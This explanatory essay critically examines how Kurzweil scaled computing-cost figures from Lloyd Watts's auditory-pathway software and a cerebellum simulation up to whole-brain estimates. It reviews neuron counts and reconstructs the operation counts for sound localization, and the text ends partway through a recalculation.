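# Whole-brain compute estimates based on simulations of the auditory pathway and the cerebellum

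## How the cost of modelling one region becomes an estimate for the whole brain

In chapter 3 of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil estimated how much computing power it would take to match a human brain. Nobody could measure this directly, and nobody can today, so he started with small parts of the brain that engineers had already modelled in software. He took the number of calculations per second that each model needed and scaled it up according to the part's share of the whole brain. Sound-processing software by the engineer Lloyd Watts, modelled on the human auditory system, gave a whole-brain figure of about 10^14 (a hundred trillion) calculations per second. A University of Texas simulation of a small piece of the cerebellum gave about 10^15. The same passage includes an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec, based on the retina, which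 also came to about 10^14.

Kurzweil wanted an estimate of how much computation a brain needs so that he could put dates on his forecasts. The price of computing had fallen fairly steadily for decades, so anyone with such an estimate can extend the trend to find the year when a given sum will buy enough hardware. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, reconstructed his argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil expected a computer to pass the Turing test, by holding a conversation that people cannot tell from a human's, by 2029. He put the "singularity", a sudden and enormous expansion of intelligence through machines, at around 2045. He reached the later date by comparing the hardware that people will be buying with 10^26 calculations per second, his total for all living humans, which depends on his estimate for one brain.

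Kurzweil estimated that if his figure for the brain's computing power were a thousand times too low, his forecast would be delayed by only about eight years. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, so he was assuming that affordable computing power would double roughly every ten months.

Kurzweil acknowledged that hardware is useless without software, and he gave the software problem its own chapter. Carlsmith (2020) returned to the hardware question in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. His reason for asking was a little different from Kurzweil's. Training an AI system involves running it many times, so an estimate of the compute needed to run a system as capable as the brain also helps to estimate the compute needed to train it.

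### Calculations and floating-point operations

Kurzweil measured computation in calculations per second (cps), but in this passage he did not say what counts as one calculation. He put Moravec's retina figure, which was in computer instructions per second, on the same scale. He also compared his brain estimates with the projected 3.6 × 10^14 cps of IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer. That figure is a peak performance rating, the most operations per second a computer could do, which real programs seldom reach.

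Most later estimates use floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored as digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. Fetching a value from memory is an instruction but not a floating-point operation, and a single floating-point multiplication consists of many simpler logical steps, so no fixed factor converts calculations per second (cps) to FLOP/s. Kurzweil's estimates are precise only to the nearest power of ten, so a factor of two or three between the units makes little difference. The choice of which operations in a program to count can matter much more.

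A computer also needs enough memory and communication capacity, as well as speed. Carlsmith assumes that both are adequate, and warns that his figures can't be used to tell which real machines would be sufficient. For example, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that simulating a mouse brain would take around 10^14 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single modern graphics processor is fast enough for that, but the largest memory on any the report cites is 288 gigabytes.

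### Copying the job or copying the cells

A functional simulation reproduces what a brain region does to its inputs without copying each neuron. Kurzweil compared it to an artificial pancreas, which measures glucose and releases insulin. Its designers have no reason to model the individual cells that do this in the body. A cell-level simulation instead computes the state of each modelled neuron at every time step, and a programmer can write one without knowing what the region is for.

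The compute needed for a cell-level simulation depends on how detailed the neuron model is. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, about the simplest model that produces electrical spikes, adds up input, loses charge over time and fires at a threshold. Zanichelli and colleagues give a figure of 4 to 40 floating-point operations (FLOP) per simulated millisecond for this model. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which also tracks the membrane channels that produce each spike, needs from a few hundred to well over a thousand. Multiplying by 1,000 milliseconds per second and 10^11 neurons gives 4 × 10^14 to 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s for a real-time simulation of the whole brain with the simpler model, and from a few times 10^16 to more than 10^17 FLOP/s with Hodgkin–Huxley. Neither total includes the synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other.

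Kurzweil also made a cell-level estimate, which was far higher than his functional ones. He assumed 10^11 neurons with 10^3 connections each, or 10^14 connections in total. If each connection can act once every five milliseconds, the brain handles about 10^16 synaptic events per second. He allowed 10^3 calculations per event for the complicated ways inputs interact inside a neuron, which gives 10^19 cps. He thought copying a particular person's memories and personality might take that much, but matching human abilities in general would not. In 2008, the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom put a network of spiking neurons at 10^18 FLOP/s, a model of the cells' detailed electrical behaviour at 10^22, and one that includes their metabolism at 10^25. AI Impacts lists these figures in *Brain performance in FLOPS*.

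In Kurzweil's estimates, reproducing a region's function without simulating its individual neurons reduces the compute required by a factor of ten thousand to a hundred thousand. The saving depends on how detailed the neuron model is, since estimates for the simplest integrate-and-fire neurons, not counting synapses, fall in the same range as his functional estimates.

### The formula and what it assumes

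Carlsmith calls Kurzweil's approach the functional method: find a part of the brain whose function an artificial system can already approximate, then scale up the cost of that system. He files both the Watts and the Texas estimates under it. The arithmetic is one division:

whole-brain estimate = cost of the model ÷ region share

The region share is the modelled region's assumed fraction of the brain's neurons. Dividing the model's compute by this share gives the same whole-brain estimate as dividing it by the number of neurons in the region, to get the compute per neuron, and multiplying by the number of neurons in the brain. Kurzweil used the share for the auditory model and the compute per neuron for the cerebellum.

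| | Watts's auditory model | Texas cerebellum simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the model | 10^11 cps | 10^8 cps |
| Size of the region | at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons | 10^4 neurons, out of 10^11 in the brain |
| Region share | 10^-3 | 10^-7 |
| Whole-brain estimate | 10^14 cps | 10^15 cps |

Watts estimated that a machine would need the 10^11 cps in the auditory column to locate sounds as well as people do. The brain has 10^11 neurons, so a share of 0.1 percent is 10^8 neurons, and the auditory calculation implies about 10^3 cps per neuron. The cerebellar calculation uses 10^4 cps per neuron. This difference accounts for the entire tenfold gap between the two totals.

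For the answer to be right, three things have to hold:

- The model does the region's job, all of it, and as well as the region does.
- The region share is right.
- The rest of the brain costs as much per neuron as the modelled region.

A mistake in any of these changes the total by the same factor. If a region were 1 percent of the brain rather than 0.1 percent, the estimate would fall tenfold. (Kurzweil wrote "at least" 0.1 percent, so by his own wording 10^14 is the high end of that calculation.) If a model did only part of what its region does, and the missing part needed nine times as much computation as the part that works, the estimate would be ten times too low. Mistakes in opposite directions can also cancel, producing a plausible total from wrong inputs.

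Carlsmith gives functional estimates, such as those based on the retina and the visual cortex, less weight than estimates that start from neurons and synapses. This is because he is unsure how much computation it would take to fully replicate what these regions do, and what the relevant part of the visual cortex is doing. He also doubts that the retina is similar enough to the rest of the brain to represent it.

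Even if all three assumptions hold, the method yields an amount of computing power that is sufficient, but not necessarily the minimum. Carlsmith compares this to planning a bridge with only one existing bridge to study. You can count its bricks and learn that 100,000 are enough, but not whether a better design would need only half as many. A program that does its region's job perfectly but inefficiently will therefore raise the estimate, while an incomplete program will lower it.

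### Where the two regions sit

The cochlea, in the inner ear, converts sound into nerve signals, which the auditory nerve carries to the cochlear nuclei in the brainstem. Many of these signals go on to the superior olivary complex, a nearby group of cells where input from the two ears first combines on a large scale. Some cells there respond to the interaural time difference (ITD), the difference in a sound's arrival time at the two ears, and others respond to the interaural level difference (ILD), the difference in its loudness between them. Both are cues to the sound's direction. The pathway continues through the inferior colliculus in the midbrain and then the thalamus, and ends in the auditory cortex on the upper side of the temporal lobe. Kurzweil assigned sound localization to regions of the auditory cortex, and his 0.1 percent refers to those regions.

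The cerebellum sits at the back of the head, behind the brainstem and beneath the large cerebral hemispheres. It helps to coordinate and time movements and to adjust them with practice. Incoming signals reach its granule cells, which are tiny and extremely numerous. Granule cells pass the signals to Purkinje cells, large neurons that each sum a very large number of inputs from granule cells. Purkinje cells provide the only output of the cerebellar cortex, the cerebellum's folded outer layer.

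### How many neurons and synapses

Kurzweil used 10^11 neurons, the usual textbook figure in 2005. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, could find no study behind this number, which became established in the literature around 1991. Its replacement, 86 billion, comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains. The researchers turned brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei and counted those that carried a marker found in most neurons. Given the variation among the four brains, Goriely calculated that the average for men could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A later study used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, with a range for the true mean of roughly 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has a good explanation for the difference, and Goriely concludes that we do not know how many neurons the human brain has.

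Using a count anywhere from 61 to 99 billion neurons hardly changes Kurzweil's estimate. At 10^4 cps per neuron, that range gives 0.6 to 1 × 10^15 cps, which rounds to 10^15 at the nearest power of ten.

How the neurons are distributed matters more. A 2024 review, *The uniqueness of the human brain*, puts 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, or 19 percent, in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the large hemispheres. That number is uncertain, since the three studies the review compares give averages from 10 to 21 billion. Most of the brain's neurons are cerebellar granule cells. AI Impacts, in *Scale of the Human Brain*, notes that a granule cell has only a few synapses, while a Purkinje cell can have up to 200,000.

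Synapse counts are much less certain than neuron counts. AI Impacts started from about 20 billion neurons in the neocortex, which is nearly all of the cerebral cortex, with 7,000 synapses each, or 1.4 × 10^14 in total. It found no convincing synapse densities for the rest of the brain, so it guessed the whole-brain total from the neocortex's share of the brain's volume (about 80 percent) and energy use (about 44 percent). Dividing the neocortex total by each share gives a range of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses. Electron microscopes now allow direct counts in small samples of human cortex. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* reports an average of 0.41 synapses per cubic micrometre in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region involved in memory, and cites 0.49 for a region of the temporal lobe. At the lower density, 1.4 × 10^14 synapses would fill about 340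 cubic centimetres. That is a plausible, though somewhat small, volume for the cortex's grey matter, so the older total is probably the right order of magnitude.

Because of these proportions, the whole-brain estimate depends heavily on whether a region's share is measured by neurons. Scaling up a perfect model of the entire cerebral cortex by neuron count would multiply its compute by about five, while scaling by energy use would multiply it by 2.3 and scaling by volume by only 1.25. If compute follows synapses more closely than cells, then a neuron with a handful of synapses should not count the same as one with 200,000, and the compute per neuron measured in one region may be far off for another.

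## What Watts's auditory model reproduced

Kurzweil based his auditory estimate on the work of Lloyd Watts, who wrote software models of the early stages of hearing between 1998 and 2002. In *Commercializing Auditory Neuroscience*, Watts (2007) recalls that personal computers were then just reaching 1 GHz, or a billion clock cycles per second. For the first time, an ordinary machine could run such models in real time, processing each second of sound in a second or less.

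Watts explained his method in a 2003 paper, *Visualizing Complexity in the Brain*, which Kurzweil quotes at length. Watts built functional simulations, starting at the ear, where scientists understand the auditory system best, and working inward. He wanted each stage to run on live sound, so that he couldn't avoid inconvenient inputs, and to be detailed enough to check against measurements of the real system.

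### The cochlea and the cochlear nucleus

Sound entering the cochlea travels along a strip of tissue called the basilar membrane. High frequencies shake the near end most and low frequencies the far end, which separates the sound into its component frequencies. Watts imitated this with a chain of digital filters, described in his patent *Efficient computation of log-frequency-scale digital filter cascade* (2006), filed in 2000. Sound enters at the filter for the highest frequency. Each filter weakens its own frequency and passes the signal to the next, which is tuned to a slightly lower frequency. The program takes an output after each filter. The chain has 60 filters for each of ten octaves (doublings of frequency), giving 600 outputs about 1.2 percent apart in frequency.

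A digital filter updates its output for every sample of the sound, so running 600 of them takes a lot of computation. Watts avoided most of it by running the lower octaves at lower sample rates. A sound must be sampled at more than twice its highest frequency. The top octave of filters removes the highest frequencies before passing the signal down, so the next octave can run at half the rate, the one below it at a quarter, and so on. All ten octaves together take about twice the computation of the top one, instead of ten times.

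Watts put the number of inner hair cells, the sensory cells that supply most of the auditory nerve's input, at about 4,000 in a human cochlea, so his model had one filter for every six or seven of them. In *Reverse-Engineering the Human Auditory Pathway* (2012) he described the resolution of his early models as "near biological". That seems fair for this stage, because neighbouring hair cells respond to almost the same frequencies.

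The basic design came from the engineer Richard Lyon. Lyon (1984) found that, for the same amount of computation, a single chain of filters provides about three times as many channels as a typical bank of separate filters. The chain also matches the motion of the basilar membrane much better, because Lyon derived it from the physics of a wave travelling along the cochlea.

After filtering the sound, a cochlea model has to imitate the hair cells. The version that Lyon (1983) used for two-eared hearing keeps the positive half of each vibration and sets the negative half to zero, because hair cells respond mainly when their hairs bend one way. An automatic gain control then turns quiet signals up and loud ones down, with each channel's setting depending partly on its neighbours. This compresses the wide range of audible loudness into one that nerve fibres can carry. Kurzweil wrote that Watts's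 cochlea model also had compression and gain control, and that it reproduced masking, in which one sound makes another harder to hear.

The next stage is the cochlear nucleus, where different groups of cells extract different features from the same signals. Kurzweil's notes, which he based on a diagram by Watts, include five such groups:

- Multipolar cells measure the energy at each frequency.
- Spherical bushy cells sharpen the timing of the signal so that later cells can compare arrival times at the two ears.
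- Globular bushy cells pass on timing and amplitude for the comparison of loudness.
- Octopus cells detect sudden changes, such as the start of a sound.
- The dorsal cochlear nucleus detects sharp edges in the spectrum and calibrates for background noise.

These are probably the five parallel paths that Kurzweil attributed to the model. He described each group's function but gave no equations, so we can't tell from his account how closely the software matched the cells.

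### Timing differences between the ears

Suppose that a distant sound comes from 30 degrees to the right of straight ahead, and that the listener's ears are 20 cm apart. The sound has to travel about 20 cm × sin 30°, or 10 cm, further to reach the left ear. At 343 metres per second this takes 0.29 milliseconds, which is the ITD. (The calculation ignores the head itself. If the sound has to bend around a spherical head, the answer is 0.30 milliseconds, so at this angle the simplification hardly matters.)

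The brain first measures this delay in the medial superior olive, part of the superior olivary complex. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit that could measure it. In his circuit, nerve fibres from the two ears act as delay lines leading to a row of cells, and each cell responds most when signals from both ears reach it at the same moment. For the sound in the example, the most active cell is the one whose wiring holds back the right ear's signal by 0.29 milliseconds. The position of the most active cell indicates the direction of the sound.

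A computer can do the equivalent with cross-correlation. For each frequency channel, it calculates

C(τ) = Σ R(t) × L(t + τ)

where R and L are the signals at the right and left ears, τ is a trial delay, and the sum runs over a short stretch of time t. If the left signal is a copy of the right one that arrives 0.29 milliseconds later, C is largest when τ is 0.29 milliseconds. At 44,100 samples per second, the rate for compact discs, that is a delay of 12.9 samples. A program that can only shift the signal by whole samples would choose 13, and conclude that the sound came from 30.4 degrees.

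In his 2004 patent *Computation of multi-sensor time delays*, Watts calculated that 600 frequency channels and 200 trial delays would require 44,100 × 600 × 200, or about 5.3 billion, multiplications per second. A 1 GHz processor doing one multiplication per clock cycle would need more than five seconds to process each second of sound.

Watts avoided most of this work by comparing only the times of peaks. In each channel for each ear, his program finds samples higher than both their neighbors and records their times and heights. It then matches each peak from one ear with a peak from the other and subtracts the times. If the samples are too far apart to time a peak accurately, the program can fit a curve through the points around it to estimate where the top is.

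Matching the peaks can be ambiguous, because each cycle of a steady tone is identical to the next. A 500 Hz tone repeats every 2 milliseconds, so in the example the left ear could be 0.29 milliseconds behind the right or 1.71 milliseconds ahead of it. Watts set a maximum delay of about 0.5 milliseconds for microphones spaced like human ears, which rules out the 1.71-millisecond lead.

This limit still leaves several possible delays at high frequencies. A 3,000 Hz tone repeats every 0.33 milliseconds, so the left ear could be 0.29 milliseconds behind, 0.04 ahead or 0.38 ahead, all within the limit. If the same source also produces a 2,000 Hz tone, the left ear could be 0.29 milliseconds behind or 0.21 ahead for that tone. Only 0.29 behind fits both tones. Watts's program collects the possible delays from all its channels and looks for one that fits many frequencies. It can also compare the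 rise and fall in the height of the peaks, which is easier to match because it repeats less often.

Echoes are another difficulty because they reach the ears from the wrong direction. The patent includes an optional step that emphasizes the start of each sound and suppresses whatever arrives shortly after.

Cross-correlation and peak matching both find the interaural time difference (ITD), but Watts expected peak matching to need far less computation. If he was right, a whole-brain estimate scaled up from peak matching would be lower than one scaled up from cross-correlation.

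### Loudness, the inferior colliculus and pitch

The head also blocks some of the sound on its way to the far ear. The ILD in decibels is 20 × log10(R/L), where R and L are now the amplitudes at the right and left ears. A sound with twice the amplitude at the right ear has an ILD of 6 decibels. Low-frequency sounds bend around the head and lose very little amplitude. The head blocks much of the sound only when the wavelength is about the size of the head or smaller, and a wavelength of 20 cm corresponds to roughly 1,700 Hz. At high frequencies the ILD can reach about 20 decibels, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sound localization 2*, which is a tenfold difference in amplitude. The ILD changes so much with frequency that a sound at 30 degrees, which has an ITD of 0.29 milliseconds, has no single ILD.

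Cells in the lateral superior olive, next to the medial one, compare the levels. The ear on their own side excites them and the opposite ear inhibits them, so in effect they subtract the opposite ear's signal. Because the cochlea has already compressed both signals on a roughly logarithmic scale, the subtraction gives something close to the ratio in the formula. The inhibition passes through a relay, the medial nucleus of the trapezoid body, which appears in Borisyuk's diagram of the auditory pathway but not in Kurzweil's list of the regions that Watts modelled. The omission may not matter, because a functional simulation can subtract the signal directly without modelling the relay.

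Timing and level information both go on to the inferior colliculus. Kurzweil wrote that Watts's model represents the "normalizations and adjustments" made there, and his notes describe the region as the main place where different representations of sound come together. This is the vaguest stage in Kurzweil's account, and it is hard to model. UConn Health's *Movie Gallery* explains that the medial and lateral superior olives send their signals to different zones of the inferior colliculus, so its cells don't all simply add the two cues together. University of Rochester's *Computational Models for Central Auditory Neurons* notes that most models of the region's neurons describe their responses to only one kind of stimulus. Researchers at Rochester are working on a model that covers several kinds, including sounds that fluctuate in loudness and harmonics that are slightly out of tune. Watts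 probably didn't have a complete model of this region in 2002.

Pitch requires another calculation, which Kurzweil's list does not assign to any region. A voice with a pitch of 100 Hz repeats every 10 milliseconds in all the frequency channels that contain its harmonics. A program can find this repetition by comparing each channel with a delayed copy of itself, using the same cross-correlation formula but with longer delays and one ear's signal in both places. If a second person speaks at the same time with a pitch of 160 Hz, another set of peaks appears at a delay of 6.25 milliseconds, and the program can pick out both pitches.

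A plot of these comparisons for every channel is one kind of correlogram. Slaney and Lyon's *On the Importance of Time* uses the word for several similar ways of summarizing the timing information in the cochlea's output. Watts described his correlograms as "event-based", which presumably means they used the times of peaks, as his ITD method did.

### What Watts demonstrated

In 2001 and 2002 Watts gave real-time demonstrations of the cochlea model, ITD and ILD displays, correlograms, and a program that detected several pitches at once. His 2007 paper has examples of some of these. In one, the software extracts the pitches of a man and a woman speaking together. Another plots the ITD and ILD for a sound to the right of a pair of microphones. Western Sydney University's *Modelling the Human Auditory System* credits Watts as the first to use Ella Fitzgerald and Louis Armstrong's recording of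 "They Can't Take That Away from Me" in a live demonstration of a cochlea simulation. Fitzgerald's vibrato is visible as a wiggle in the display.

The demonstrations are good evidence that these programs ran in real time and gave sensible results on at least some real sounds. They are much weaker evidence of accuracy. We can't tell from a display that puts a sound on the right whether the program would be wrong by one degree or ten, or how well it would work with several sources in an echoing room.

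Watts also had help from eight leading auditory neuroscientists. He built a model of each component and then validated it with the researchers who had done the original experiments. They were well placed to notice if a stage had the wrong properties. But Watts's summary does not report how closely the outputs matched recordings from real cells, and a match at each stage would not guarantee that the whole system could hear as well as a person.

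Watts did not yet have a model of the whole auditory pathway to test. In his 2012 paper, he wrote that by 2003 computers could run models of the processes in the cochlea and brainstem "in isolation", and that 2 GHz computers with eight virtual cores now made it possible to simulate more advanced auditory processes simultaneously. In 2003 he had expected that a realistic model of the full pathway might be ready between 2015 and 2020, after a decade of work by a large team.

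Kurzweil's list of modelled regions has sixteen entries, most of them in the brainstem and midbrain. It includes the auditory cortex, but without a description of what the model computes there. Watts credited research available by 2011 with identifying the cortical regions that separate mixtures of sounds and understand speech. So in 2005 the cortex was probably just a box in Watts's diagram, not a working simulation. This is a problem for Kurzweil's estimate, which uses the auditory cortex to work out the modelled region's share of the brain.

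### Kurzweil's comparison with human listeners

Kurzweil made a much stronger claim for the model than that it ran and gave sensible output. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he said that Watts had put it through psychoacoustic tests, which measure what people can hear, and that its results were very similar to those of human listeners. In chapter 4 of *The Singularity Is Near* he wrote that the software could match the intricacies that subtle experiments had revealed in human hearing. Kurzweil (2006) repeated the claim about psychoacoustic tests, while conceding that the results did not prove the model perfect. (He also described all fifteen regions in a diagram of the model as auditory cortex, although most of the regions in his own book's list are elsewhere.)

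Kurzweil did not say in any of these places which tests Watts ran, how many people took them, or what the scores were. The passage in the book cites Watts's website and a web page titled "The Law of Accelerating Returns, Part II", named after Kurzweil's own theory of technological progress. There seems to be no published listening test that compares Watts's software with people.

Watts wrote that the demonstrations were "based on well-established neuroscience and psychoacoustic findings", which is a weaker claim than saying that the model reproduced those findings. If an engineer designs a cochlea model to compress loud sounds because human ears do, finding that it compresses them only confirms that the program works as intended. A real test would use sounds or tasks that played no part in the design. Watts may have done this informally, and Kurzweil may have seen the results, but nobody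 else can check them.

For comparison, Lyon (2011) showed that a related chain of filters gives an excellent fit to data on how well people detect tones in noise, with fewer adjustable parameters than earlier filter models. The result covers only one hearing ability, but Lyon specifies the ability, the data and the competing models.

Kurzweil was also not a neutral observer, at least by 2008. *Voice Processor based on the Human Hearing System* (Watts, Massie and colleagues, 2008), a presentation by Watts's company, lists him among the company's investors and advisers.

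Kurzweil also wrote that Watts had used the model as the first stage of a speech recognizer, and that it could pick out one speaker from background noise. This claim has better support, because Watts's company spent two years on speech recognition in noisy places and later sold a product that isolates a voice.

### From the hearing model to a phone chip

Watts founded the company Audience in 2000. It worked on speech recognition from 2002 to 2004, then decided there was more money in cleaning up phone calls from noisy places. The mobile phone market was enormous, and callers wanted to be heard clearly. Audience's main product became a two-microphone noise suppressor.

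Watts described the system in five steps. First, the Fast Cochlea Transform, a version of the filter chain, separates the incoming sound into frequencies. The software then labels the components of the sound with attributes such as pitch, start time and, if there is more than one microphone, direction. Next, it groups components with similar labels, on the assumption that they come from the same source, and follows each source over time. It then selects one source, usually the caller's voice. Finally, an inverse transform turns the selected components back into sound that the phone can transmit.

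Engineers more often separate a sound into frequencies with the fast Fourier transform, which many programs update every 10 milliseconds. At a pitch of 200 Hz, a speaker's vocal cords release a pulse of air every 5 milliseconds, so two pulses pass between updates. The Fast Cochlea Transform updates with every sample, which lets the software follow individual pulses and use their spacing as a cue to which sounds belong to the voice. It also has finer frequency resolution at the low end, where a voice's separate harmonics are. In one of Watts's examples, a loud siren overlaps with speech, and the added detail makes it much easier to tell the two apart. In another, a phone handset on a street corner recovers a voice from the noise of a passing car, a nearby conversation and a ringing phone.

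Audience ran listening tests on its A1010 chip under an international standard for testing noise suppression, and Watts and colleagues reported the results. The tests covered six types of noise, including music and a single competing voice, at three noise levels. Turning the suppressor on raised the average opinion score by 0.77 points, on what is normally a five-point scale. These figures come from Audience, which also led the work on the 2007 standard for noises that change over time. The listeners were rating the quality of phone calls, and a chip can score well on that without working like human hearing, making the same mistakes, or locating sounds as accurately as a person.

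Watts acknowledged that the product differed from the brain. The brain computes with spikes on slow biological hardware, while Audience used ordinary digital numbers on fast silicon. A phone also has to turn its analysis back into sound to send over the line, and this inverse transform takes computation that hearing doesn't need. But the phone only has to isolate the caller's voice, not understand the words or keep track of the other sounds in the street.

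Watts assumed when he started the company that brain-like algorithms would need special chips because they required so much computation. By 2006 he was finding customers for both chips and software that ran on a phone's existing hardware. The choice depended more on practical details, such as whether the phone could accept a second microphone, than on computing power. Phone processors of the time were far slower than the 10^11 cps that Watts estimated for human-level localization, but they could isolate a voice well enough for a phone call.

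## From 10^11 operations for locating sounds to 10^14 for the brain

Kurzweil gave no source for either number in his auditory estimate: the 10^11 cps that Watts thought human-level sound localization would need, and the region's 0.1 percent share of the brain.

### Where the 10^11 figure came from

Kurzweil's endnotes to this passage cite three works by Watts. Two are papers, one from 1993 on simulating networks of spiking neurons and one from 2000 on the mechanics of the cochlea. Judging by their titles, neither is about locating sounds. The third is the application for the time-delay patent, which Kurzweil cites for a sentence about the interaural time difference. In the granted patent, Watts puts the computation needed for cross-correlation at 5.3 billion multiplications per second, but that is only about a nineteenth of 10^11.

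Kurzweil also quotes Watts's 2003 paper elsewhere in the book. When Watts summarized that paper in 2007, he said he had extrapolated trends in computing power to predict when a full model of the auditory pathway would be possible, but he didn't say how many operations per second the model would need. In slides from 2008, Watts took his date for "brain-like computing capability", 2025, from a book Kurzweil published in 1999.

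Watts most likely gave Kurzweil the figure privately. Kurzweil disclosed in an endnote that he advised Watts's company, so they would have had plenty of chances to discuss it. However, when Kurzweil relied on a private communication from the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio in the same chapter, he said so. Without a written source, we can't tell how accurate "human-level" localization had to be, or whether Watts was thinking of one sound at a time or several.

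We can be fairly sure that 10^11 was not the measured compute usage of the software that Watts demonstrated. Kurzweil estimated that personal computers in 2005 performed a little over 10^9 cps, and Watts had used older ones. For 2003, Watts described single-core machines running at 1.4 GHz. If such a processor did four arithmetic operations per clock cycle, its peak performance was 5.6 × 10^9 operations per second, and about 18 of them running at peak would have been needed to reach 10^11.

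So the figure must be a projection of what human-level localization would need. This is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's statement, in the same paragraph, that Watts's group had already created "functionally equivalent re-creations" of the brain regions involved. If they were equivalent, about 10^9 cps was enough, and the same arithmetic gives only 10^12 for the whole brain. The software was not yet equivalent if human-level localization needs 10^11. Both claims could be true only if the equivalent version ran about a hundred times slower than real time, but Watts's demonstrations were meant to show the software running in real time.

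### Counting the operations

Watts's calculation isn't public, but his patents describe the design in enough detail for a rough reconstruction. We can use the reconstruction to check whether 10^11 is reasonable, but not to determine how he got it.

The first cost is the chain of filters. A common type of digital filter takes five multiplications and four additions for each sample of sound. If each of the 600 channels has one of these, and there are two ears, the cost is

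2 ears × 600 channels × 44,100 samples × 9 operations ≈ 4.8 × 10^8 operations per second

Running the lower octaves at lower sample rates, as Watts did, brings this down to about 10^8.

Cross-correlation takes much more computation. Watts's 5.3 billion covers only the multiplications, for 600 channels and 200 trial delays. The program also has to add each product to a running total, which doubles the count to about 1.1 × 10^10 operations per second.

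The total for filtering and cross-correlation is therefore about 10^10, a tenth of Watts's estimate.

Using more channels would bring the estimate close to 10^11. With one for each of the cochlea's roughly 4,000 inner hair cells, cross-correlation alone would take 7 × 10^10 operations per second. Including pitch detection would also bring it close. Kurzweil introduced the 10^11 figure while discussing how to separate several speakers on a conference call, which uses pitch and speech cues as well as direction. Detecting pitches down to 80 Hz requires delays of up to 12.5 milliseconds, or about 550 samples. With 600 channels, that takes 2.9 × 10^10 operations per second for each ear. Pitch detection for both ears plus localization therefore takes about 7 × 10^10. Both totals round to 10^11, so the figure is reasonable for a program that tries every delay in every channel.

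A more efficient program needs far fewer operations. If the trial delays are one sample apart, 200 of them cover 4.5 milliseconds. Covering Watts's limit for a human head, about half a millisecond in each direction, takes only 45 delays, which reduces the number of operations for cross-correlation to 2.4 × 10^9. Steps of one sample are a little coarse, about two degrees for a sound straight ahead, but the program could estimate positions between them with little extra computation.

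Watts's own peak-matching method needs even less computation. Each channel produces at most one main peak per cycle, so channels spread evenly over the ten octaves from 20 Hz to 20,000 Hz produce at most about 1.7 million peaks per second at each ear. Finding them takes about 10^8 comparisons per second for the two ears. In one version, Watts collected the delays from each 33-millisecond video frame and accepted a group of delays as a single source if its spread was small enough. Timing, matching and grouping the peaks adds 1.7 × 10^8 operations per second, assuming a generous 100 operations per pair. Even with every filter running at the full sample rate, the total is about 8 × 10^8 operations per second, which an efficient program could manage on a 1 GHz computer.

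| Method | Operations per second |
| --- | --- |
| Peak matching, including filters | 8 × 10^8 |
| Cross-correlation, 600 channels, 45 delays | 2.4 × 10^9 |
| Cross-correlation, 600 channels, 200 delays | 1.1 × 10^10 |
| Cross-correlation, 4,000 channels, 200 delays | 7 × 10^10 |

All four methods measure the same cue, but the most demanding uses almost a hundred times as many operations as the least demanding. Any whole-brain estimate based on them would vary by the same factor. However, the least demanding program is a fair substitute for the most demanding one only if it locates sounds as well, which can't be determined by counting operations.

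### Which neurons to count

To estimate the region's share of the brain, Kurzweil counted neurons in the auditory cortex, but the stages Watts modelled in any detail are in the brainstem and midbrain.

The superior olivary complex, where the brain first compares the two ears' signals, is tiny. Farid, Lukyanenko and colleagues (2025, *Individual variability in the nuclei of the human superior olivary complex*) examined the brainstems of twelve people with normal hearing. In all twelve they found the medial superior olive, a column one to three neurons wide in cross-section and 3.7 to 6.0 millimetres long.

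Watts's slides similarly listed cross-correlation separately from "cortical functions", which included extensive pattern matching, tracking objects and associative memory. A program that calculates time differences doesn't perform any of these functions.

Watts's target of 2015 to 2020 for a full model is weak evidence that the 10^11 was not meant to cover the cortex's work too. The target depended partly on computers getting faster. Kurzweil projected that personal computers would go from 10^9 cps in 2005 to 10^16 in 2025. At a steady rate of growth, they would pass 10^11 in about 2011, several years before Watts expected the full model. The evidence is weak because Watts was also allowing for a decade of work and further progress in neuroscience.

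One source for the number of neurons in different auditory regions is *The Auditory System*, a set of lecture slides by Cariani, Oxenham and Tramo, which shows the numbers 3,000, 30,000, 500,000 and 10 million beside a diagram of the pathway from the cochlea to the cortex. A later slide identifies the first two as inner hair cells and auditory nerve fibres in humans. Their positions suggest that the 10 million refers to the primary auditory cortex, the first cortical area to receive sound, and the 500,000 to a stage below it. The slides don't give a species or a source for these two numbers.

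Other evidence supports the figure of 500,000 neurons. *Immunocytochemical profiles of inferior colliculus neurons in the rat* cites a count of about 400,000 neurons in the human inferior colliculus, the main auditory centre of the midbrain. The count comes from one five-month-old baby. In rats, the colliculus has about 350,000 neurons, and the auditory regions below it have 61,000 to 66,000 in total, about 18 percent as many. If the proportion is the same in people, the human colliculus and the regions below it have about 470,000 neurons in total. The total could be twice that if the baby's count was for only one side of the brain.

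The figure of 10 million neurons is harder to believe. If the cerebral cortex has 16 billion neurons in about 500 cubic centimetres of grey matter, then 10 million would occupy only 0.3 cubic centimetres across both hemispheres. That seems small even for the primary auditory cortex, and the areas around it also process sound. Kurzweil's 0.1 percent, or 10^8 neurons, would occupy about 3 cubic centimetres, which is more plausible. So he may have had roughly the right size for the auditory cortex. But the auditory cortex also helps people to understand speech and recognize music, so a program that only locates sounds should not be counted as doing the work of all its neurons.

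### Recalculating the whole-brain estimate

If we keep 10^11 cps and use the slides' figure of 10 million cortical neurons, the region share is 10^-4 and the whole-brain estimate rises to 10^15 cps. With 500,000 neurons in the brainstem and midbrain, the share is 5 × 10^-6:

10^11 cps ÷ (5 × 10^-6) = 2 × 10^16 cps

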